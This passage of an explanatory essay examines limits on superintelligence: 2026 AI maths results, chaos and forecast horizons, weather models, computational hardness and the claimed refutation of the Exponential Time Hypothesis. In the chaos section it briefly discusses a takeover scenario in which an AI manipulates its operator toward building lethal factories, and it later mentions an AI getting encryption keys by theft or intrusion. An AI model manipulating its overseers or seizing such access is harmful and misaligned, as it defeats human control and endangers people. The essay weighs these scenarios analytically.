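Other results of 2026 fit the same pattern. One is the proof that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop infinite speeds under the Navier–Stokes equations, even without an outside force. Tao writes that it followed one of the expected routes. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with a lot of help from AI, built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had already tried. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them.

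Claude also needed many attempts to prove, in August, that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie where the Riemann hypothesis places them. Scientific American reports that it had tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself to check its work. Anthropic describes the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' earlier ideas. Maynard said at the time that none of these approaches could lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the November proof used a different approach.

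### Recombination and new concepts

People also make many of their greatest discoveries by combining known ideas. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he relied on a link between elliptic curves and modular forms that other mathematicians had already proposed. A mind that can hold more of mathematics at once can find combinations that no specialist would think of. This is close to what Deutsch would predict, since Claude's advantage may be largely speed and memory. But that advantage was enough to help solve a problem that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859, which answers Kelly's question by showing that people were not at the maximum in at least one field.

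The 2026 results are weaker evidence about the abstraction barrier. Mathematicians distinguish between proving statements and building theories, which can require new concepts. For example, nobody could subtract three from two until someone introduced negative numbers. AI systems have proved theorems using concepts that people had already developed, but it is not yet clear whether they have introduced any of comparable importance. Understanding AI suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. In biology, a system would also have to check whether its new concept matched anything in a living cell.

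## Chaos and the limits of prediction

A machine could understand a system perfectly and still fail to predict it. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially, which mathematicians call sensitive dependence on initial conditions. If most important tasks depend on detailed forecasts of such systems, greater intelligence may help little.

### The prediction horizon

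Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error δ. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is roughly δ × e^(λt). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If λ is 0.69 per day, for example, an error doubles every day. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon:

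T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Take a system in which a temperature error doubles every day, and a user who can tolerate an error of 8 degrees.

| Error at the start (degrees) | Horizon (days) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 9.6 |
| 0.001 | 13 |
| 0.000001 | 22.9 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same 3.3 days. Doubling a 13-day horizon would take measurements about 8,000 times as precise. The horizon therefore depends mainly on λ and only weakly on the starting error, as Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in their review *Predictability*.

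The system determines λ, and the user's purpose determines Δ. A more intelligent forecaster can extend the horizon only by designing better instruments, which reduce δ, or by correcting mistakes in the equations, which also cause errors that grow. Thinking harder about the same measurements does not extend the horizon once the equations are right.

Some chaotic systems can be predicted much further ahead than others. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), chaotic activity in neurons typically becomes unpredictable in less than a second. If the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle is chaotic, errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much, so the chaos hardly matters to anyone making plans today.

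The formula is also a simplification because it assumes a tiny error and an average growth rate, whereas real errors grow faster at some times than at others. In a system with both large and small features, such as the atmosphere, small errors can grow much faster than large ones, which makes the limit stricter than the formula implies.

### The pinball example

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts used a simplified game of pinball to show how soon prediction can fail. Three disks form a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 centimetres.

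Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel to each other and a tiny distance d apart.

1. The disk is curved, so the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives. A difference of d/R in the surface therefore turns into a difference of at least 2d/R between the outgoing paths.
3. The ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk. By then the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart.

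With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five.

| Bounces | Uncertainty, starting from the width of an atom |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 millimetres |
| 4 | 0.00006 millimetres |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 10 | 1 millimetre |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

After 12 bounces, the uncertainty is larger than the radius of a disk, so one possible path may lead to the centre of the next disk while another misses it. The rules of the game are simple geometry, so the player's difficulty doesn't come from failing to understand them.

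The horizon formula gives the same answer, with λ equal to ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. It also shows that the horizon grows slowly as precision improves. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could plan about three bounces ahead, while a machine a million times as precise could plan about 12.

Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for δ. Without it, a more precise measurement could always let us predict another bounce. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the product of the uncertainties in an object's position and velocity is at least ħ/2m, where m is the object's mass and ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain, and the bounces amplify that uncertainty. A full quantum calculation would not remove this limit, because the region where the ball might be spreads as fast as the ordinary error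 does. After a few more bounces, the calculation gives some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere on the board.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the scale at which the uncertainty principle limits precision, but for an object as heavy as a pinball the scale is much smaller. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could in principle start with an uncertainty of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than the width of an atom. That would allow about 22 bounces instead of 12. In practice, the surfaces of the ball and disks are made of vibrating atoms, so 12 is still a generous estimate of what any player could achieve.

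### Superintelligence without omniscience

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, build a general argument on chaos. They consider a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics, so any limit they find also applies to lesser machines. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. To do many tasks well, an agent has to predict the results of its choices.
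2. In a chaotic system, any uncertainty about the present soon makes detailed predictions unreliable.
3. Some uncertainty always remains, because instruments have finite precision, theories are approximate, and heat and quantum effects disturb things at small scales.
4. Some systems that people care about are chaotic, including the weather and parts of the brain.
5. There are therefore tasks that even a superintelligence can't do very well.

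Heninger and Johnson argue that approximate knowledge of the present does not give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. They are answering the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the entire future if it knew the position of everything at one instant.

They accept that chaos leaves some things predictable. Nobody can say a year ahead whether it will rain in London on 5 December, but past records give a good estimate of the chance. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so past averages are a poor guide.

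The premises are well supported and the conclusion follows from them, but it applies only to some tasks. Heninger and Johnson agree that many other tasks leave ample room to do better than people.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make AGI harder to build. If neurons amplify molecular-scale disturbances, a computer might have to simulate the molecules to reproduce a brain. This would be a serious obstacle to predicting what a particular person will think next, but it is a much weaker objection to AGI, which doesn't require simulating a brain. People can design aircraft reliably, so their skill can't depend on the unpredictable details of chaotic activity. If thinking benefits from some randomness, a computer can use a random number generator.

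### What a capable agent can do about chaos

A limit on prediction can be far above human skill. In the pinball example, the limit is 12 bounces and a precise human player might manage three. People have landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox despite chaos. A critic who concludes that machines could achieve little more would have to show that people have already found almost all the useful regularities in the world. That claim would be very hard to prove, and it would imply that human science is nearly finished.

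A capable agent can also avoid chaos. Heninger observes that professional pinball players win by keeping the ball where its motion is predictable, rather than trying to predict long series of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points, and wait for the ramp to return it.

An agent that can't avoid a chaotic system may be able to control it. The sensitivity that makes such a system hard to predict also makes it easy to steer, because a small push has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to redirect a spacecraft from monitoring the solar wind to visiting a comet, with very little fuel. The controller only needs a forecast that lasts until the next correction.

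To control a chaotic system, an agent needs a steady supply of information about it. An agent that loses contact with the system soon loses its influence as well, and other agents may be pushing the system in different directions. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani calculate in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* that tracking a simple chaotic system takes λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time, or one bit each time the error doubles. Tracking a system whose errors grow in several independent directions takes more.

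Chaos limits how far ahead any agent can predict, but a faster agent can control systems that change too quickly for people. If errors double every 10 milliseconds, tracking them takes at least 100 bits per second, about ten times the rate of deliberate human thought. Reflexes can handle some fast systems but not others. Most people can balance a broom upright on one hand but not a pencil. The pencil isn't chaotic, but its tilt grows exponentially, as errors do in a chaotic system. In the fifth of a second a person takes to react, a broom's tilt roughly doubles, while a pencil's grows about sevenfold. A machine that reacts in a few milliseconds can balance both.

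Many goals do not require long-range forecasts. People deal with rain mainly by building roofs, which work whenever it rains. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know how strong the worst storm in a century is likely to be, but not when it will come. A sensible planner, human or machine, prefers plans that work under many conditions.

Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something to its operator that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories the AI can use to kill everyone. No amount of intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because some link in it would be chaotic, but an AI that could watch events and intervene repeatedly would not need to plan the whole chain in advance.

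### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best test of these arguments, because meteorologists have measured how good forecasts are and how fast their errors grow. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though meteorologists often credit it to Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from that gave a limit of about two weeks.

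Lorenz's contribution, in 1969, was to explain why better measurements might never overcome such a limit. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger features. Suppose an error takes six days to spread from weather systems 1,000 kilometres wide to the whole globe, three days to reach those systems from features half as wide, a day and a half for the step before that, and so on. The total is

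6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 days

Suppose, with invented numbers, that any initial error, however small, ruins the global forecast within 12 days. Measuring features down to 1 kilometre instead of 2 might then extend the forecast by only about eight minutes. This limit is stricter than the one given by the ordinary horizon formula, in which every tenfold improvement adds the same amount of time. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for the stricter limit.

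Lorenz used a very simplified model, but more realistic ones also show a limit. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran ICON, a German forecasting model based on the laws of physics, with ten different sizes of starting error. The horizon lengthened steadily as they reduced the error to a tenth of its present size, but further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept. Other studies that Vonich and Hakim cite put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

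These results are evidence about the atmosphere only to the extent that the models are accurate. A direct test would need a second Earth, identical except for one tiny disturbance.

### What AI weather models have shown

Developers of AI weather models train a neural network on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a longer forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures. An older estimate was that forecasting from past data would require 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks can generalise from days that are only partly similar.

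AI weather models also need far less computing time. In Selz and Craig's earlier study, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), a set of three-day forecasts took 16 hours of processor time with Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. A set from ICON at a similar resolution took 2,900 hours, and a smaller set at high resolution took 1.3 million hours.

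The 2023 study tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig ran several forecasts whose starting conditions differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement error. The differences grew enormously within hours in ICON but slowly in Pangu-Weather, where their energy was about 100,000 times too small after three days. Taken at face value, this slow growth would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. With starting errors of today's size, however, Pangu-Weather's errors grew at a roughly realistic rate.

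Newer models have the same weakness. Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models, and none consistently reproduced the butterfly effect. Tiny errors grew quickly in some models, but the cause was rounding errors in the computer. In two models, this growth disappeared when the researchers switched from graphics chips to ordinary processors. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

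These findings concern the models, not the limit on prediction. The atmosphere still has a butterfly effect even if a forecasting model leaves it out.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI weather forecasts are so good partly because the models lack the butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast features such as individual clouds. A model trained on these data learns how clouds affect large weather systems on average, without simulating the clouds and the errors they would introduce. The researchers compared versions of Pangu-Weather that advance in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed rapid error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. For forecasting large weather systems, ignoring unpredictable details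 can work better than modelling them.

### Forecasts beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. They took 732 starting times in 2020 and looked for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts:

1. They ran GraphCast from the recorded weather and compared the forecast with what actually happened.
2. They calculated how each number in the starting conditions had affected the forecast's error.
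3. They adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, then repeated the process many times over longer and longer periods.

The adjustments were about as large as typical measurement errors, but they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases with longer adjustment periods, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and still had some skill at 33 days.

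Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim say their method can't yet improve real forecasts. They claim that suitable starting conditions exist, which they think would be unlikely if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks. They think small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

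GraphCast's own chaos could instead explain this result. Its errors double about once a day, so tiny adjustments at the start can greatly change its forecast weeks later. Someone who knows the real weather can choose adjustments that make the forecast match it, even if unpredictable small-scale events helped cause that weather. The need for ever finer adjustments fits this explanation. For periods longer than 14 days, Vonich and Hakim had to use 64-bit numbers because ordinary 32-bit ones were not precise enough.

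They also tried the adjusted starting conditions in Pangu-Weather. At four days the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The smaller improvement suggests that some of the adjustments corrected real mistakes in the weather records, while others only compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Only the first kind bears on how good real forecasts could become. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, since the AI models lack the process that is supposed to cause the limit.

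The best daily weather forecasts are useful for nine or ten days. If the usual estimates of the limit are right, even a superintelligence could add perhaps a week, mostly by obtaining better measurements. If Vonich and Hakim are right, it could add several weeks. Neither gain would let anyone predict which afternoons will be rainy next summer. But a few more days of warning before a hurricane would be valuable, and Heninger and Johnson's argument gives no reason to think that people would find a way to provide it before a machine did.

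## Problems too hard to compute

Chaos limits forecasts because forecasters can't measure the present exactly. Other problems would stay hard even with perfect measurements. No program can solve an undecidable problem in every case. Programs can solve an intractable problem, but the hardest cases would take too long to be practical. Computational irreducibility is the weakest of these barriers, since it only means that nobody can find a result faster than by working through every step.

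### Undecidable problems

A program halts if it eventually finishes. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt on that input. The proof starts by assuming that such a program exists.

1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer.
2. A programmer could use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D asks H whether that program halts when it receives its own text, and then does the opposite. If H answers "halts", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
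3. Now give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong. H therefore can't exist.

Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that mathematics has a similar gap. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from the axioms. The halting problem helps explain why. If the axioms proved only true statements and could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does, a computer could decide whether any program halts. It would run the program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or the computer found a proof that it never would. Turing showed that no such method exists, so for some programs that run forever, the axioms cannot prove that they do.

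These theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but many individual cases are easy. Anyone can see that a program that counts down from ten will stop. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that people know how most well-designed programs work, even though no general method can determine what an arbitrary program computes.

### Intractable problems

Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. Finding a group is much harder, because there are more than 10²²⁰⁰ possible groups of 300 among 3 billion users, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

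Computer scientists use two classes to describe this difference. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and most researchers expect the answer to be no. Tens of thousands of problems, including the friends problem, are NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

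The table shows how large a problem a computer can handle with a trillion steps, and with a million times as many.

| Steps needed for n items | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | about 40 | about 60 |
| 1.1ⁿ | about 290 | about 435 |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for n items, each extra item doubles the work. A million is about 2²⁰, so a million times more computing adds only about 20 items. If a method takes n³ steps, the same increase allows 100 times as many items, because 100³ is a million. A better method can help more than better hardware. If a computer can handle 40 items with the 2ⁿ method, the faster computer could handle 60, but a method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps could handle 290 on the original computer.

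### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, described computational irreducibility in the 1980s and made it a central idea of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells with one black cell and produces a new row at each step. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour in the next row. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that colour. The result looks random in places, and Wolfram believes the only way to find the millionth row is to compute all the rows before it.

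Some simple rules behave differently. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. This produces nested triangles, and a short formula gives the colour of any cell without computing the rows in between.

Wolfram's evidence comes mainly from experiments with many such programs rather than from proofs. Even where he is right, irreducibility limits a thinker less than intractability does. A computer can still get the answer early if it runs each step faster than nature does. People also rarely need every detail. Nobody can track all the molecules in a tyre, but a simple law gives the pressure.

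### The argument that hardness keeps machines near human level

The technology writer Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, have both used hard problems to argue that AI will change less than many people expect. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen fills in the missing steps of their argument roughly as follows:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP.
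2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small, so the best possible agent solves only slightly larger ones than people do.
3. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
4. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run, even when many AIs earn them.

Naam applied similar reasoning to AI that designs AI. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the work, which is enough for a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, only 70% of the AI's own level. Gwern replies that the AI could instead copy itself, which takes almost no work and produces a mind at 100% of its level. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computing power, but an AI or its owners can acquire more.

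### Replies to the argument

NP-hardness describes how hard a problem is in the worst case, so the claim that most tasks are NP-hard doesn't show that typical cases are hard. In the travelling salesman problem, a driver has to visit every place on a list and return home by the shortest route. With 20 places, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. Yet researchers have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 places, because their programs can rule out huge numbers of routes at once. Gwern also cites planning software that solved logical puzzles with over a million variables and 100 million conditions. According to Computational Complexity, researchers used to give up on a problem once they had proved it NP-complete, but now they try other approaches.

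Many users don't need the best answer either. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the best. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and about 85 years of processor time, but a delivery company could have used the route without waiting for the proof. Approximation doesn't always help, because for some problems, such as finding the largest group of mutual friends, even getting reasonably close to the right size is NP-hard.

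Complexity classes also ignore constant factors. If two programs both need a number of steps proportional to n³, but one runs a thousand times faster, the faster one can handle problems ten times as large in the same time. For exponential methods the gain is small, as the table shows, so this reply works only for some problems.

An agent can also change the problem. A robot has difficulty finding its way through an ordinary warehouse, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor. Engineers avoid hard searches in a similar way. A comment on *10 quick takes about AGI* gives the example of computer chips, which have far too many possible designs for anyone to test them all. Someone who did not know that modern chips exist might conclude that designing one was impossible.

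Finally, a small advantage can decide a contest. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each round, it wins a contest of 101 rounds about 84% of the time and one of 1,001 rounds about 99.9% of the time. Small improvements can also matter in business when profit margins are thin. If a shipping company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, better planning that cuts its costs by 1% raises its profit by almost a third. But this reply depends on competition or thin margins, and a slightly better search for a cancer drug is worth little if it still finds nothing that works.

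Gwern adds that intelligence has mattered despite diminishing returns. A house mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but is not obviously 284 times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still came to dominate the planet.

### Problems that are hard in practice

Some problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. A complexity researcher who posts as lazygraduatestudent made this objection to Gwern and gave the example of working out who would win a game of Go from a random position if both sides played perfectly. Turning the galaxy into a quantum computer might not be enough to solve one such position. An AI could still beat every human player without being able to solve these positions.

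Encryption is a more important example, because its designers look for problems with no easy cases. A cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. If testing each key used only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit (the Landauer limit), testing them all would take more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. lazygraduatestudent concludes that people could keep messages secret even from a superintelligence.

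Gwern replies that spies rarely attack the mathematics of encryption. They steal the key, break into the computer at either end or listen to the keyboard. lazygraduatestudent agrees, but points out that an AI needing physical access is not all-powerful and that people would at least know what to guard. Both points are sound, since strong encryption blocks one route to the information and its value depends on how well people block the others.

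The energy calculation also assumes that nobody finds a shortcut, and no one has proved that common ciphers lack one. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Scott Aaronson expects AI to find new algorithms that break some current encryption.

### People face the same barriers

These theorems do not distinguish between brains and chips. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson observes that if P and NP differ, this limits all ordinary digital computers and plausibly human brains. To outdo people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

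The physicist Roger Penrose, the best-known dissenter, argues that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove, so their minds must do something no computer can. The usual reply is that such a statement, called a Gödel statement, is true only if the system is consistent. Mathematicians can't be certain of that for any powerful system, and a computer can also reason that the statement is true if the system is consistent.

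The barriers alone therefore can't limit artificial general intelligence to human ability, because people perform far below what the barriers allow on some hard problems. For example, nobody could find the shortest route through 85,900 places by hand.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the sequence by testing every possibility looks hopeless. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and a computer that tested a trillion a second would need about 10²⁸ years to test them all. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a simplified model where the chain bends only along a cubic grid. Naam used protein folding as one of his examples of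 exponential difficulty.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins in an international test whose organisers kept the measured structures secret. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists regard scores above about 90 as comparable to laboratory measurements. By 2022 the company had published predictions for about 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold's success is consistent with the theorem. It learned from about 170,000 known structures and from comparisons between related proteins, and it predicts the final shape without simulating how the chain folds. Natural proteins are also not the worst case. Evolution favours chains that fold quickly and reliably, since a cell cannot use a protein that takes too long to fold. Some parts of the problem remain unsolved, such as proteins with no fixed shape or with several.

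This example supports Genewein and colleagues' conclusion that known limits rarely show whether a particular useful ability is possible. To show that an ability is impossible, a critic would have to prove that it requires solving the hard problem exactly, in the cases that arise in practice and at sizes no machine can handle. The proof about grid models established none of this for natural proteins.

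### A theorem about learning human-like thought

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues try to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they do not claim that a human-like machine is impossible in principle.

Their imaginary engineer has ideal conditions. The engineer can draw perfect examples of situations and human responses, and may use any learning method. The resulting program must not exceed a certain size, and only has to choose a suitable response slightly more often than chance. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

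1. Suppose an efficient method always finds such a program when one exists.
2. Consider a puzzle about a source of data. Either a short program reproduces the data perfectly, or no short program does better than chance. The task is to decide which.
3. The engineer could run the learning method on the data and test the program it produces on new examples. If the program beats chance, a perfect one must exist.
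4. The method would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently. But the puzzle is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would have an efficient solution too.

The conclusion assumes that some problems in NP can't be solved efficiently, even by programs that make random choices. Most researchers accept this, but the assumption about the data is more doubtful.

In a 2024 reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy objected that the theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible source of data, including sources built to hide the answer to an NP-hard puzzle. Human behaviour is one particular source and may be much easier to learn. Guerzhoy adds that a valid proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that real learning systems favour some patterns over others.

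The theorem's proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would apply to learning to label photographs, which machines do well. Van Rooij's defenders can reply that nobody has identified the property that makes human behaviour easy to learn, but language models are direct evidence that some of it is learnable. The OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct next token in human-readable code a typical probability of about 47%, whereas random guessing among 100,000 tokens would give it 0.001%. Predicting text is only part of human behaviour, so this doesn't prove that the rest is learnable, but it does show that a proof about all possible data can't settle the question.

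### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Claims of hardness rested partly on several conjectures, some of which AI disproved in 2026. The most important was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that can be described with n switches and a list of rules that each involve at most three of them. One rule might require switch 5 to be off unless switch 2 or switch 8 is on. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

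On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it. Genewein and colleagues include both refutations in their list of recent work by AI. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(C × n × ln ln n ÷ √(ln n))

where C is a constant. If C were 1, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million switches and 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ switches. It keeps shrinking relative to n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c.

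In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) illustrate one version of the method with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying would give the wrong total.

1. The method adds a dial, T, that gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. The count then becomes a formula in T, which here is the straight line 5 − 2T.
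2. At T = 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. They have three solutions and one solution, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
3. The method also works out the slope of the line, −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the count from 3 to 5, the right answer for the original puzzle.

Larger puzzles need curves instead of straight lines, and most of the difficulty lies in making them split into small enough parts.

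The method has no practical use yet. If C were 3, it would be faster than trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof for puzzles with a few rules per switch and found that the proof guarantees no gain for any puzzle anyone could ever write down. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost no one outside the field would see immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

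The refutation matters more for theory. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems can't be solved much faster than they are now. Those arguments no longer work as they stand, but most need only a small change. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. The weaker hypothesis implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. Many of the old results still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

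The new method also speeds up, in the same theoretical sense, other hard problems that a computer can translate into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. One example from *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) is choosing as many people as possible from a social network so that no two are friends. The method does not help with some other hard problems. Computational Complexity notes that the best general methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution has to be connected, such as choosing the fewest sites that form a single network.

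*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that, besides the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers using AI also refuted standard conjectures about how hard it is to find three numbers that add up to zero and to find the shortest routes between all pairs of places. People had believed these problems were hard largely because no one had found better methods. Part of the apparent difficulty therefore came from the limits of human ingenuity, although the gain for 3-SAT is far too small to remove the practical barrier.

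### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. The closest result concerns its algebraic version, which Anthropic and OpenAI both settled on 23 November. Their proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

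In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the algebraic result had raised it to 96%. The next day he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. On 3 December, the blog *Computational Complexity* disagreed and advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

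A proof that P and NP differ would confirm that some problems have no method that is fast in every case, for people or machines. A proof that they are equal might change little if the best method for solving NP problems took n¹⁰⁰ steps for n items, which for 50 items is far more than 2⁵⁰. But if the method were fast, a computer could find any reasonably short mathematical proof almost as easily as it can check one.

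## Whether living systems and societies can be modelled

A programmer can tell a computer exactly what it means to find the shortest route through 20 cities. Nobody has an equally exact description of an organism, a mind or an economy. These are complex systems, whose behaviour is hard to derive because they have many interacting parts. If no mathematical description of them is accurate enough, more computing power won't help, because the computer will still be working from an inaccurate description.

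### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

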